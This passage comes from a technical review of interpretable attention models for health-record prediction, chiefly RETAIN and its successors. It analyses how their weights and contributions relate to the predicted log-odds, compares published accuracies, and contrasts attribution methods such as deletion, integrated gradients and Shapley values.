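RETAIN's exact split no longer holds after this step, because the whole context vector determines which ReLU units are active. We could hold the active units fixed for one patient, as RETAIN's formula holds α and β fixed. The log-odds would then split into terms for measurements, gaps and demographics, plus a constant that differs between patients. *TA-RNN* instead measures importance by α, β and their product, which leave out both the measured values and the output network. By that measure, four tests of memory, thinking and daily functioning matter most, but the weights can't show whether a given patient's scores raised or lowered the risk.

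### A separate decay for each code

In *Interpretable Representation Learning for Healthcare via Capturing Disease Progression through Time*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced Timeline, a model that learns how quickly each code loses its influence instead of treating time the same way for all codes. This is useful because heart failure a year ago is much more relevant to a patient's health today than influenza a year ago. They trained the model on US Medicare claims from people with breast cancer to predict which of 18 disease groups would be the main reason for the next hospital stay.

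Each code $c$ has two learned numbers, a starting level $\theta_c$ and a speed of decay $\mu_c$. If the code occurred $\Delta t$ days before the date of the prediction, its influence is

$$\delta(c, \Delta t) = \sigma(\theta_c - \mu_c\,\Delta t)$$

Every code starts training with $\theta = 1$ and $\mu = 0.1$, which gives an influence of 0.73 on the same day, 0.50 after 10 days and 0.12 after 30. In the trained model, the influence of acute epiglottitis (a throat infection) is close to zero after 10 days, that of influenza after 20, and that of alcoholic cirrhosis after about 100. For heart failure, $\mu$ became negative, so the influence rises with time and soon approaches its limit of 1.

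These curves show how long a code remains useful for predicting the reason for a hospital stay in these patients, which is different from how long the disease lasts. Bai and colleagues consider the curves consistent with medical knowledge, and the contrast between influenza and heart failure is sensible. But cirrhosis doesn't go away after 100 days, and neither does the risk from it. High blood pressure is also a lasting condition, yet its curve starts low and fades quickly. They explain that it is too common to help with the prediction.

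Timeline also lets the codes at a visit affect one another. Each code $n$ distributes attention over all the codes at its visit, with weights $a_{nx}$ that sum to 1. The visit's embedding works out as

$$v = \sum_x \varphi_x\, u_x, \qquad \varphi_x = \sum_n \delta(c_n, \Delta t)\, a_{nx}$$

Here $u_x$ is the embedding of code $x$, and $\varphi_x$ is the weight that Bai and colleagues report for it. The split is exact up to this point, but the visit embeddings then enter a bidirectional LSTM, and the prediction comes from its hidden state, so the log-odds can no longer be split. The weights are also always positive, and each code has the same weight for all 18 disease groups, whereas in RETAIN it would have a separate contribution to each.

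The weight $\varphi$ can mislead even as a description of the visit embedding. One of Bai and colleagues' example patients has a visit with two codes, breast cancer with a weight of 1.87 and an office consultation with a weight of 0. Because each code's attention sums to 1, the weights at a visit add up to the total of the codes' δ values. No δ can exceed 1, so the consultation's δ is at least 0.87, nearly half of the total, and all of it has gone to the cancer code. Deleting the consultation would therefore lower the weight of breast cancer to 1 or less, even though the consultation's weight is 0.

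By the same rule, the other published example probably contains an error. A visit with three codes has weights of 1.94, 1.74 and 0, which add up to 3.68, but the formula allows a total of at most 3. The second weight, 1.739 before rounding, also appears in the table for the first patient, so it may have been copied by mistake.

TALE-EHR, the model in *Time-Aware Attention for Enhanced Electronic Health Records Modeling* (2025), also learns decay curves, but they show how far back to look when predicting a given disease, rather than how long a past code such as influenza matters, as in Timeline. When the model predicts acute kidney injury, the weight on past events falls rapidly with time. For chronic diseases, the weight falls gradually and has a long tail.

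Another approach, ATTAIN, multiplies an attention weight by a decay function and applies the product to the LSTM's memory at each past event:

$$C^* = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\delta(t - t_i)\,C_i$$

The combined weights do not show exactly which past events drove each prediction, although *Time-Aware and Power-Law Retention Gating Mechanisms in LSTMs*, a survey of such models, says they do. The memory $C_i$ also contains information from events before $i$, so a weight on it, like a weight on any hidden state, cannot be attributed to event $i$ alone.

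### Weights on visits only

Dipole gives up the code level altogether. It has no β, only weights on hidden states. Ma and colleagues tried three ways of computing the raw score for an earlier state $h_i$ when the current state is $h_t$:

$$w^\top h_i + b, \qquad h_t^\top W h_i, \qquad u^\top \tanh(W[h_t;\,h_i])$$

The formula on the left, which Ma and colleagues call location-based attention, uses only the earlier state, while the other two compare it with the current state. Ma and colleagues criticize RETAIN for using location-based attention, which they say ignores the relationships between visits. This is only partly fair, since RETAIN's networks have already read all the later visits when they compute a score. Comparing the two states didn't reliably improve Dipole, and on the general Medicaid data the location-based version was the most accurate of the three.

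After forming the context vector $c_t$, Dipole combines it with the current state in one more nonlinear step:

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W_c[c_t;\,h_t])$$

A softmax layer then predicts the codes of the next visit. The log-odds can't be split exactly into contributions from individual codes, or even visits, because the hidden states mix the visits together and the tanh then mixes the context vector with the current state. *RetainVis* builds on RETAIN instead for this reason.

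To interpret the embedding matrix, Ma and colleagues list the ten diagnosis codes with the largest values for each coordinate. In a model trained on people with diabetes, one list grouped heart diseases, another nerve damage, and a third mental health conditions. These lists suggest what each coordinate represents, but they are the same for every patient, so they can't show why a particular patient has a high risk score.

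### Dropping the visit weight

PredictPTB makes the opposite choice and keeps β without α. Its context vector is

$$c = \sum_j \beta_j \odot v_j$$

and an LSTM running in both directions produces β. AlSaad and colleagues argue that the visit weights are redundant because the code-level weights already contain them. In one sense this is correct. Multiplying β by an α between 0 and 1 gives another vector with entries between −1 and 1, which a network could have produced directly.

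Without α, visits no longer share a fixed total weight. Ten identical visits with the same β have ten times the effect of one, as in logistic regression on counts, and adding visits no longer shrinks the contributions of earlier ones. In the worked example, dysrhythmia would contribute 2.00 with or without a third visit, as long as β stayed the same. This makes contributions easier to compare between patients with short and long records, but it also lets the log-odds grow with the number of visits.

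The published model applies a nonlinear function to each visit's embedding, which makes the split inexact. If that function is a ReLU, the split can easily be made exact again by leaving out the coordinates that the ReLU has set to zero at that visit and giving the embedding's constant its own term. No similar correction works for a sigmoid, which AlSaad and colleagues mention as an alternative.

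Adapting the model to preterm birth also affected what its contributions can mean. AlSaad and colleagues did not have the length of each pregnancy, so they counted back from the delivery and made predictions one, three, six and nine months before it. One month before delivery, a pregnancy that will last 39 weeks is in about its 35th week, while one that will end at 34 weeks is only in about its 30th. Codes for routine care late in pregnancy are therefore more common in the full-term group, and the model can give these codes negative contributions simply because the women in that group are further along. AlSaad and colleagues cite an earlier study that got similar accuracy whether it timed predictions by the delivery or by how far along the pregnancy was, but that comparison did not cover contributions.

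### Weights on the inputs themselves

RETAIN's β applies to coordinates that have no medical meaning, so finding the important codes takes an extra calculation. In *An attention based deep learning model of clinical events*, Kaji, Zech and colleagues (2019) wanted weights that a doctor could read directly. Their model uses intensive care records from MIMIC-III and takes 225 inputs per day, such as the highest blood pressure or whether the patient received a certain drug. It predicts sepsis, heart attack and treatment with the antibiotic vancomycin over stays of up to 14 days.

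The model has no embeddings. For each input $k$, let $x_k$ be the list of its 14 daily values. The model computes a weight for each day and multiplies:

$$a_k = \mathrm{softmax}(W_k x_k), \qquad y_k = a_k \odot x_k$$

The weighted values $y_k$ then go into an LSTM. Each weight belongs to a named input on a particular day, but because the LSTM comes after the weighting, the log-odds don't split exactly into contributions from each input. Kaji and colleagues also acknowledge that a weight doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the risk.

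A less obvious limitation is that the softmax runs over the days separately for each input, so each input's weights sum to 1 over the stay even if the input is useless. The weights can therefore suggest on which days blood pressure mattered, but not whether it mattered more than a drug. For example, an important measurement that matters equally on each of the 14 days would get a weight of about 0.07 every day, while a useless one could get 0.9 on day 1 and look 13 times as important that day. Yet Kaji and colleagues list the inputs with the largest weights on each day as the most influential.

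The weight for an early day also depends on the values from later days, because $W_k$ multiplies the whole list. When the full record is available, the model's output for day 3 can reflect a blood pressure reading from day 10. Kaji and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of next-day predictions by hiding the later values.

The highest weights often fell on treatments. For one patient with a heart attack, the model gave high weight to nitroglycerin, a standard drug for chest pain. For a patient who later received vancomycin, it gave high weight to another antibiotic and a drug that raises blood pressure. Kaji and colleagues warn that a model based on such inputs would only repeat doctors' earlier judgments. Reading the weights directly made this pattern easy to notice, though they are a poor measure of how much each treatment mattered.

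### Models from 2026

*TA-RNN-Medical-Hybrid* (Jafari, Zamanifar and Farhadi, 2026) extends TA-RNN with embeddings from outside the patient data. It maps each diagnosis to SNOMED, a large dictionary of medical concepts and the relations between them. A language model encodes each concept's description, a graph network encodes its relations, and the embedding joins the two. The embedding stays fixed while the rest of the model learns to predict deaths in intensive care. Using outside knowledge could help with rare codes, which appear in too few patients' records for a model to learn a good embedding from scratch.

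Their measure of a disease's contribution departs from RETAIN's:

$$C_d(t) = \alpha_t\,\lVert u_d\rVert$$

The factor $\lVert u_d\rVert$ is the length of the disease's embedding. Since the embeddings are fixed before the model is trained on any deaths, so is the ranking of any two diseases at the same visit, and it is the same for every patient. The measure uses neither β nor the output layer, and it can't be negative. In the earlier worked example, it would give dysrhythmia, with the embedding (1.0, 0.4), and the protective drug, with (−1.0, −0.4), the same contribution of 0.86, whereas RETAIN's formula gives 1.60 and −1.60.

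Jafari and colleagues then divide each patient's totals by the largest one and label every disease above 0.70 as severe. The top disease always scores 1, so every patient with a mapped diagnosis has at least one severe disease, even those with a very low predicted risk. Only α comes from the trained model, although Jafari and colleagues say the explanations are faithful because the model generates them itself.

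A better measure may have been available. The text describes the output layer as a multilayer network, but the printed formula has a single linear layer. If the formula is right, the log-odds split exactly into contributions from each diagnosis, with separate terms for demographic data and possibly for time. The model averages the embeddings of the $K$ diagnoses at a visit, so each diagnosis would contribute $\alpha_t\, w^\top(\beta_t \odot u_d)/K$.

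Other recent work starts from the premise that the weights alone aren't an explanation. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) adds attention layers to StageNet, a recurrent model for health records, to create StageAttn. It interprets StageAttn by combining the attention weights with their gradients. This takes about a fifteenth of the time of Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank record to the real one. Like RETAIN's contributions, the resulting scores reflect how the output responds to each weight, but they need not add up to the log-odds.

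Some larger systems now use RETAIN as a component. In *RASPER*'s equations, both weight networks run in chronological order, without the reversal that gave RETAIN its name. *RePrompT* (Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Ross and colleagues, 2026) connects RETAIN to a language model. RETAIN processes the patient's codes, and its output becomes a soft prompt, a set of vectors that the language model receives as if they were words. The language model's parameters stay fixed, while RETAIN and the layers around it are trained to predict death or readmission.

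α and β still exist in this system, but the context vector now passes through all the layers of the language model before it affects the prediction, so the exact split is gone. The codes also reach the language model by another route. A separate language model has already written a summary of the patient from the same codes and the discharge notes, and that summary is part of the input. Even a perfect account of what RETAIN did with a diagnosis would leave out the effect of the same diagnosis in the text.

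## Does the readable design cost accuracy?

RETAIN predicted heart failure as accurately as an ordinary recurrent network, which doesn't show how individual codes affect its predictions. In later comparisons on other data, the two models' AUCs differed by at most 0.006. Newer models often do better than both, but usually not because they give up readability.

### The heart failure test

Choi and colleagues gave every model the same 18 months of codes, ending at the diagnosis date for cases and at the matched case's diagnosis date for controls. They used 75% of the patients for training, 10% for choosing the models' settings, and 15% for testing. The test set had about 580 cases and 4,300 controls.

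Two of the competing models, logistic regression and a multilayer perceptron, received only the number of times each code appeared. The multilayer perceptron was a simple neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. A plain recurrent network with two GRU layers of 256 units each received the visits in order, as RETAIN did.

| Model | Input | AUC | Standard deviation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
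| Logistic regression | Code counts | 0.790 | 0.011 | 0.327 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Code counts | 0.826 | 0.010 | 0.296 |
| Plain recurrent network | Visits in order | 0.871 | 0.008 | 0.258 |
| RETAIN | Visits in order | 0.871 | 0.008 | 0.256 |

The loss is the cross-entropy on the test set, and lower is better. Unlike the AUC, it depends on the predicted probabilities as well as the ranking of patients. Predicting the average risk of 11.8% for every patient would give a loss of 0.364.

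The plain network and RETAIN have AUCs of 0.8706 and 0.8705, so both rank about 87 of every 100 case-control pairs correctly. The difference is far smaller than the standard deviation of either AUC.

A tie within this error rules out a large loss of accuracy, but not a small one. If the two errors were independent, the difference between the AUCs would have a standard deviation of about 0.011, so RETAIN's true AUC could be 0.02 lower or higher than the plain network's. The actual uncertainty is probably smaller, because both models scored the same patients and an unusually easy test set would help both. Choi and colleagues don't report a standard deviation for the difference. They estimated the standard deviation of each AUC with a bootstrap, which recalculates a result on many random resamples of the data. This shows how much the AUCs depend on the choice of test patients, but not how much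 they would change if the networks were retrained from different starting values.

RETAIN's lead over logistic regression is much more certain. The lead is 0.08, almost six times the standard deviation of the difference, even if we assume independent errors.

RETAIN took longer to train because it needed about 30 passes through the training data, compared with about 10 for the plain network. Each pass took about the same time, 10.8 seconds for RETAIN and 10.3 for the plain network. Training therefore took roughly five and a half minutes instead of two, a difference that hardly matters for a dataset of this size.

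### Predicting the next visit

In another experiment, Choi and colleagues used all 263,683 patients in the source data. After each visit, the models predicted which of 283 diagnosis groups would appear at the next one. The main measure was Recall@5, the percentage of the next visit's diagnoses that are among the model's five highest-ranked guesses. For example, a model that has one of a visit's two diagnoses in its top five scores 50% for that visit.

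| Model | Recall@5 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 43.15 | 55.84 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 50.72 | 65.02 |
| Plain recurrent network | 55.18 | 69.09 |
| RETAIN | 54.25 | 67.74 |

Here RETAIN is slightly worse than the plain network, by 0.9 points on Recall@5 and 1.4 on Recall@10. Choi and colleagues give no standard deviations, but each patient's average recall must lie between 0% and 100%, so with about 39,500 test patients the standard error of each figure is at most 0.25 points. The choice of test patients is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

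For this task, logistic regression and the perceptron received the combined codes from up to ten past visits. The perceptron had no information about the order of those visits, yet its Recall@10 was close to the 65.81 of a recurrent network with simple attention. Choi and colleagues conclude that the next diagnoses depend more on how often a disease has appeared than on the order of events. This makes sense for chronic illness, since a patient with diabetes codes at eight of the last ten visits will probably get another one. Timing still seems to help, because the plain recurrent network beat the perceptron by 4.5 points on Recall@5, and the count-based models did slightly better with the last ten visits than with the whole history.

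The importance of frequency may also be why RETAIN did worse than the plain GRU. RETAIN's visit weights sum to 1, so repeated codes don't automatically add up, whereas the GRU's state can change a little more with each repeat. The two other attention models in the experiment have the same constraint and also did worse than the plain GRU. Choi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Were the simple models at a disadvantage?

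In the heart failure test, the perceptron's AUC was 0.036 higher than logistic regression's. Both models received the same counts, but the perceptron could learn combinations of codes. RETAIN's AUC was 0.045 higher than the perceptron's, probably because RETAIN could also use the order of the visits.

Logistic regression can also use timing if its inputs record it. For example, Choi and colleagues could have counted each code separately for the last month, the five months before that, and the year before that. The model would then have had 1,845 inputs instead of 615, with a separate coefficient for valve disease in the last month. Such a model is still easy to read, but they did not test one. They also left out boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The experiment therefore shows that RETAIN beats logistic regression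 on undated counts, but better inputs might have closed much of the gap. Tuning may also have favored RETAIN. Choi and colleagues describe a random search over its layer sizes and dropout rates, but give only the final settings for the other models.

Timing was probably also more useful in this study than it would be in practice, because each case's record ends at the diagnosis. Yuan and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with childbirth. Choi, Schuetz and colleagues had earlier tested a GRU in *Using recurrent neural network models for early detection of heart failure onset*, but they used the same numbers of cases and controls, evidently the same patients, so their test is not an independent check.

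On other tasks, the advantage of recurrent networks has been smaller. AlSaad and colleagues used records from pregnancy up to one month before delivery to compare RETAIN with a perceptron that received code counts. RETAIN had an AUC of 0.795 and the perceptron 0.790. The women had only about seven visits each during that period, so there was less of a sequence to learn from.

*Language Models Are An Effective Patient Representation Learning Technique* (2020) cites two larger comparisons of neural networks with simpler methods. Rajkomar and colleagues found that logistic regression without information on the order of events predicted hospital deaths, readmissions and long stays almost as well as a combination of three complex neural networks. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, boosted trees and random forests (which also combine decision trees) consistently beat neural networks on a range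 of outcomes. A large lead over simple methods, like the one in the Sutter data, is therefore unlikely to appear everywhere.

### Comparisons by the developers of newer models

Papers that introduce a new model often include RETAIN for comparison, and the new model usually performs better. Its developers have a reason to tune it more carefully than its competitors, and they may never publish a comparison in which it performs worse. *DeepMPM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces one such model, an LSTM with visit and coordinate weights that predicts deaths among intensive care patients. The table shows its AUC and those of three models from earlier sections.

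| New model | Outcome | Plain recurrent network | RETAIN | New model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetainEX | Heart failure, Korean insurance records | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.954 |
| RetainEX | Cataract, Korean insurance records | 0.953 | 0.959 | 0.975 |
| PredictPTB | Preterm birth, one month before delivery | – | 0.795 | 0.822 |
| TA-RNN | Death, MIMIC-III | – | 0.731 | 0.733 |
| DeepMPM | Death, MIMIC-III | 0.832 | 0.827 | 0.850 |

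The comparisons between RETAIN and the plain network are more trustworthy than the new models' wins, because the new models' developers had less at stake in which older model did better. RETAIN was 0.001 behind the plain network for heart failure, 0.006 ahead for cataract and 0.005 behind for deaths. The *RetainVis* team wasn't entirely neutral, because it included two of RETAIN's developers, but Yang and colleagues had no such connection.

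RetainEX is the best evidence that readability need not reduce accuracy. Its log-odds split exactly into contributions from individual codes, yet its AUC for heart failure was 0.048 higher than the plain network's. Information about the time between visits explains little of this gain, because RetainEX still reached an AUC of 0.946 without it. *RetainVis* attributes the rest of the improvement over RETAIN to the second embedding matrix. But RetainEX also reads the visits in both directions, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

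PredictPTB reads in both directions as well. AlSaad and colleagues credit its higher accuracy to the simpler attention mechanism, but they changed the direction and the embeddings at the same time. Reading in only one direction may lower RETAIN's accuracy more than the exact split does. Yang and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that reading the visits in reverse made DeepMPM less accurate, though they give no figures. None of the three papers reports a version of RETAIN in which only the direction differs.

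TA-RNN's advantage over RETAIN is too small to matter. The average difference over 15 runs was 0.002, or two more correctly ranked pairs per thousand. *TA-RNN* calls this marginally significant, with a P value of .05. A more useful experiment in the same paper removed both sets of attention weights but kept the time information. The model still predicted Alzheimer's disease about as well, so the weights had little effect on accuracy. Its F2 score, which combines precision and recall with more emphasis on recall, changed by at most 0.004 in four comparisons, rising in two and falling in two.

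The two MIMIC-III studies also show why AUCs from different papers are hard to compare. Both predicted deaths among about 7,500 patients from the same database, but RETAIN scored 0.731 in one and 0.827 in the other. This difference is several times larger than the margin by which the new model beat RETAIN in either study. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues also gave the models DRG codes, which are billing categories assigned after a hospital stay to summarize the patient's condition and treatment.

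Timeline is not in the table because Bai and colleagues did not compare it with RETAIN. They compared it with Dipole, and on their larger dataset Timeline correctly predicted the main reason for the next hospital stay 53.0% of the time and Dipole 52.3%.

### Does RETAIN work at other hospitals?

Rasmy, Wu and colleagues (2018) ran the largest independent test in *A study of generalizability of recurrent neural network-based predictive models*. They evaluated RETAIN on more than 150,000 patients with heart failure and more than a million controls, from nearly 400 hospitals in the Cerner Health Facts database. RETAIN had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.79 for logistic regression, so its advantage is not peculiar to Sutter Health, but the lead is less than half as large as in the original experiment.

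Accuracy varied between hospitals and between groups of patients. When Rasmy and colleagues trained RETAIN at one hospital and applied it at others, the AUC fell by about 3.6%. This drop is modest, but about as large as RETAIN's whole lead over logistic regression. A hospital that can train a simple model on its own patients might do as well as it would with a RETAIN model trained elsewhere. All of these hospitals contributed to one company's database, so the AUC could fall further in a health system with different coding habits.

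The choice of data can matter more than the choice of model. *Neural-signature methods for structured EHR prediction* reports that RETAIN's AUC in the study by Rasmy and colleagues was only 0.769 on a smaller, balanced sample with only diagnosis codes. The higher figure came from the full set of patients, with demographic data, medications and surgery added. The same paper cites a British study by Solares and colleagues in which RETAIN reached 0.951, but says that including primary care and demographic data may have raised the score regardless of the model. Published AUCs for RETAIN on heart failure range from 0.77 to 0.95, a much larger spread than the differences between RETAIN and a plain recurrent network.

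### Where RETAIN stands now

RETAIN tied with a GRU in 2016, but it may not match the best models of 2026. *A Systematic Review of Deep Learning and Machine Learning Applications* describes a shift from recurrent networks toward transformers, which use attention to relate visits directly to one another. Recent papers mostly use RETAIN as an established baseline. *ReToP* (2026) lists it among "classical methods", alongside language models with seven or eight billion parameters. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) tests it on three asthma tasks, together with boosted trees and logistic regression on code counts.

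Transformers that use the order of events don't always predict better than older models either. *Explainable AI for Infection Prevention and Control* (2025) compares several transformers with boosted trees on records from an Irish hospital. Most of the transformers were better at predicting readmission, death and length of stay, but CORE-BEHRT, which reads a patient's history as a sequence of codes much as RETAIN does, did poorly on all three. The most accurate model overall, TabTransformer, uses a fixed table of values for each patient.

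RETAIN is still much faster than the largest systems. Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues report a running time of 0.05 seconds for RETAIN and 1.44 seconds for their own system, which combines RETAIN with a language model.

Some recent scores for RETAIN may not reflect the accuracy of the published model. *KAT-GNN* (2025) compares a new model with RETAIN, a transformer and several others, and uses the PyHealth toolkit for all the older models. PyHealth's version of RETAIN has ordering and padding errors, so a comparison that uses this code unchanged can't show how accurate the original design is.

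## If a code were removed, would the risk change by its contribution?

Removing a code from a record usually changes the log-odds by a different amount than the code's contribution, because removing it can also change α and β, which the formula for ω holds fixed.

Choi and colleagues deliberately held the weights fixed, "as the attention of doctors", to see how the prediction depends on each input. In that analogy, ω corresponds to a doctor who has decided how closely to read each visit and wouldn't reconsider after learning that one of the diagnoses was a mistake.

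### Three routes from a code to the log-odds

The full effect of a code follows from the product rule. Let $x_{l,k}$ be the entry for code $k$ at visit $l$, and suppose for the moment that it can take any value between 0 and 1. Write $q_j = w^\top(\beta_j \odot v_j)$ for a visit's contribution before multiplication by α, so that $s = b + \sum_j \alpha_j q_j$. Then

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{l,k}} = \underbrace{\alpha_l\, w^\top(\beta_l \odot u_k)}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial x_{l,k}}\, q_j}_{\text{through } \alpha} + \underbrace{\sum_j \alpha_j\, w^\top\!\Big(\frac{\partial \beta_j}{\partial x_{l,k}} \odot v_j\Big)}_{\text{through } \beta}$$

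The direct term is the coefficient in the formula for ω, and it equals ω when the code is present. The contribution does not include the other two terms.

The networks run backward through the visits, so a code can change β and the raw scores only at its own visit and earlier ones. The softmax then carries a change in one raw score to α at every visit. A code at the latest visit can therefore affect every α and β, while a code at the oldest visit can affect every α but only its own visit's β.

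Working out the derivative of the softmax shows when the α term is large:

$$\sum_j \frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial x_{l,k}}\, q_j = \sum_{j \le l} \alpha_j\, \frac{\partial e_j}{\partial x_{l,k}}\,\big(q_j - (s-b)\big)$$

The quantity $s-b$ is the weighted average of the $q_j$, so raising a visit's raw score raises the log-odds only if that visit's $q$ is above the average. In the worked example with a skin disorder, dysrhythmia and valve disease, $q$ is −0.10 for the skin visit and 2.70 for the heart visit, and the average is 2.14. A code that increases the skin visit's weight lowers the log-odds through that change, even if the code's own contribution is positive.

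The derivative describes the effect of a very small change, whereas a real code is either present or absent. Because tanh is nearly flat far from zero, the derivative can understate the effect of deleting a code. Suppose a code moves the input of one tanh from 0 to 3. That entry of β rises from 0 to 0.995, but the slope at 3 is only about 0.01. Based on the derivative alone, the code would seem to hardly affect β, although deleting it would return that entry to zero.

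### Deleting dysrhythmia

The worked example can show how much the indirect effects might matter. With the weights fixed, deleting dysrhythmia removes only its contribution of 1.60. If we rerun the networks on the shorter record, the weights may change too. The example has no trained networks, so suppose for illustration that the visit weights go from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.7, 0.3), the first visit's β becomes (0.9, 0.5), and the second visit's β stays the same.

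| | Original record | Dysrhythmia deleted, weights fixed | Dysrhythmia deleted, networks rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin disorder | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.77 |
| Dysrhythmia | 1.60 | – | – |
| Valve disease | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Log-odds | −0.86 | −2.46 | −2.02 |
| Risk | 29.7% | 7.9% | 11.7% |

After the rerun, the log-odds fall by 1.16 instead of 1.60. The difference comes entirely from the other two codes. In general, the effect of deleting code $k$ is its own contribution plus the amount by which the other contributions fall:

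$$s - s_{\text{deleted}} = \omega_k + \sum_{c \ne k} (\omega_c - \omega_c')$$

Here ω′ is a contribution in the shorter record. In the example, the skin disorder's contribution rises by 0.79 and valve disease's falls by 0.35, which gives 1.60 − 0.79 + 0.35 = 1.16.

A code's contribution can also be smaller than the change caused by removing it. If the visit weights changed as before but the first visit kept its original β, the skin disorder would contribute −0.07. The log-odds would then fall by 2.00, and the risk would be 5.4%.

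In the published heart failure charts, adding the drugs also shrank the contributions of dysrhythmia and valve disease. The total change in the log-odds includes this shrinkage, but the charts show only the drugs' own contributions under their names.

The editor in *RetainVis* measures the full effect of removing a code, because it reruns the whole model without that code. A user may therefore see a contribution of 0.5 on the chart, delete the code, and find that the log-odds change by a different amount. Both numbers are correct, but the first measures the code's contribution to the original prediction and the second measures the effect of deleting it.

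### How an uninformative visit dilutes the others

Some of these side effects don't depend on what the networks have learned. Suppose we remove the whole skin visit from the original record. The later visit keeps its β and raw score, but its α must rise from 0.8 to 1. Dysrhythmia now contributes 2.00 and valve disease 0.70. The risk rises from 29.7% to 42.6%, whereas subtracting only the skin disorder's contribution of −0.02 would raise it to 30.2%.

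Adding a visit has the opposite effect. If a new visit at the start of the record contributes nothing itself but receives a weight of $\alpha_{new}$, every other contribution shrinks by the same proportion:

$$s_{new} = b + (1-\alpha_{new})(s-b)$$

Suppose the patient also had an eye test years ago. Its codes contribute zero, and the visit gets the same raw score as the skin visit. The eye test then has an α of 0.17, and the risk falls from 29.7% to 22.8%. With ten such visits, the risk would be 9.2%. A chart of contributions would show zero for every eye test, even though together they would have reduced the heart codes' contribution by two-thirds.

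Dilution moves the log-odds toward the intercept, so it raises the predicted risk of a patient whose contributions sum to less than zero. Training can limit the effect by giving uninformative visits very low raw scores, but a softmax never makes a weight exactly zero.

Dilution also makes "removing a code" ambiguous. If the skin disorder is the only code at its visit, we can delete only the code, leaving an empty visit that still receives some of the weight, or delete the whole visit. The two choices can change the risk by quite different amounts.

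### Four ways to measure a code's effect

Single-code deletion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all take the changing weights into account. Each compares the patient's record with a different reference point.

**Single-code deletion** compares the record with the same record minus one code:

$$D_k = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } k)$$

Deleting codes one at a time to measure their effects on the risk takes one extra run of the model per code. The sum of these effects generally has no meaning, because each deletion starts from the full record.

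**Integrated gradients** come from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method starts from a baseline record $x'$, moves in a straight line to the real record $x$, and averages the full derivative along the way:

$$IG_{j,k} = (x_{j,k} - x'_{j,k}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{j,k}}\, dt$$

If the baseline $x'$ has the same visits but no codes, every code in the record goes from absent to present at the same rate. The codes' integrated gradients add up to $s(x) - s(x')$. RETAIN's log-odds for an empty record are $b$, so this total equals $s-b$, which is also what the contributions ω add up to. In practice, a sum approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of $s(x) - s(x')$.

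**Shapley values** come from game theory, where they divide a shared cost among players. Let $N$ be the $n$ codes in the record and $v(S)$ the log-odds when only the codes in $S$ are present. The value for code $k$ is

$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of code $k$ is the average change from adding that code when we add the codes one at a time in random order. If absent codes are set to zero, these values also add up to $s-b$.

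If α and β never changed, all four measures would give the same number for every code. Any disagreement between them therefore comes from the weights. The clearest case is the drug that is dangerous only after an earlier kidney diagnosis, where RETAIN can put the extra risk under the kidney code. Suppose the two codes together raise the log-odds by 1 and neither has any effect alone. For a model whose log-odds are $b$ plus the product of the two entries, the measures are:

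| Measure | Drug | Kidney diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution ω | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Single-code deletion | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The drug's contribution is zero, but deleting it removes all of the extra risk. A doctor who wants to know whether the prescription affects the score needs the deletion result here. However, deletion counts the shared effect twice.

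Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree in this example but don't always. If the log-odds depended on the square of the drug's entry instead of the entry itself, each real patient's risk would be unchanged, since 0 and 1 are their own squares. Shapley values would still be 0.5 each, but integrated gradients would give two-thirds to the drug and one-third to the kidney diagnosis, because they also use the model's output for fractional entries such as 0.3. No record contains such an entry, so the difference has no medical meaning.

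Shapley values also depend on how absence is defined. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, averages the model's output over patients who match on the inputs in $S$ instead of setting the others to zero. The reference point is therefore the average prediction, not the prediction for an empty record. For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP value is its coefficient times its difference from the mean. If hypertension has a coefficient of 0.3 and 40% of patients have it, its value is 0.18 for a patient with the code and −0.12 for a patient without it, whereas an absent code in RETAIN always contributes zero.

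That averaging can give credit to inputs that the model ignores. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model that used only three of ten inputs, on data from 442 people with diabetes. Shapley values based on matching patients were nonzero for the other seven inputs as well, while those based on a fixed baseline were exactly zero. Matching would be even harder with medical codes, because few patients share a long combination of them.

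A fixed baseline avoids this problem but can produce records unlike any in the training data, such as a patient with antiarrhythmic drugs and no heart diagnosis. One remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) does this with Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. RETAIN is trained with random coordinates of the visit embeddings set to zero, which is not the same as hiding codes.

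Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind depends on a reference point and a definition of absence, and that studies should report both. For ω, the reference is the record without the code, combined with the weights that the networks computed from the record with the code. RETAIN wouldn't normally produce that combination for any patient.

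### The case for fixing the weights

The best argument for ω is that it describes the model's final step exactly. The contributions show how the model produced this patient's score, but not what it would have given a different record.

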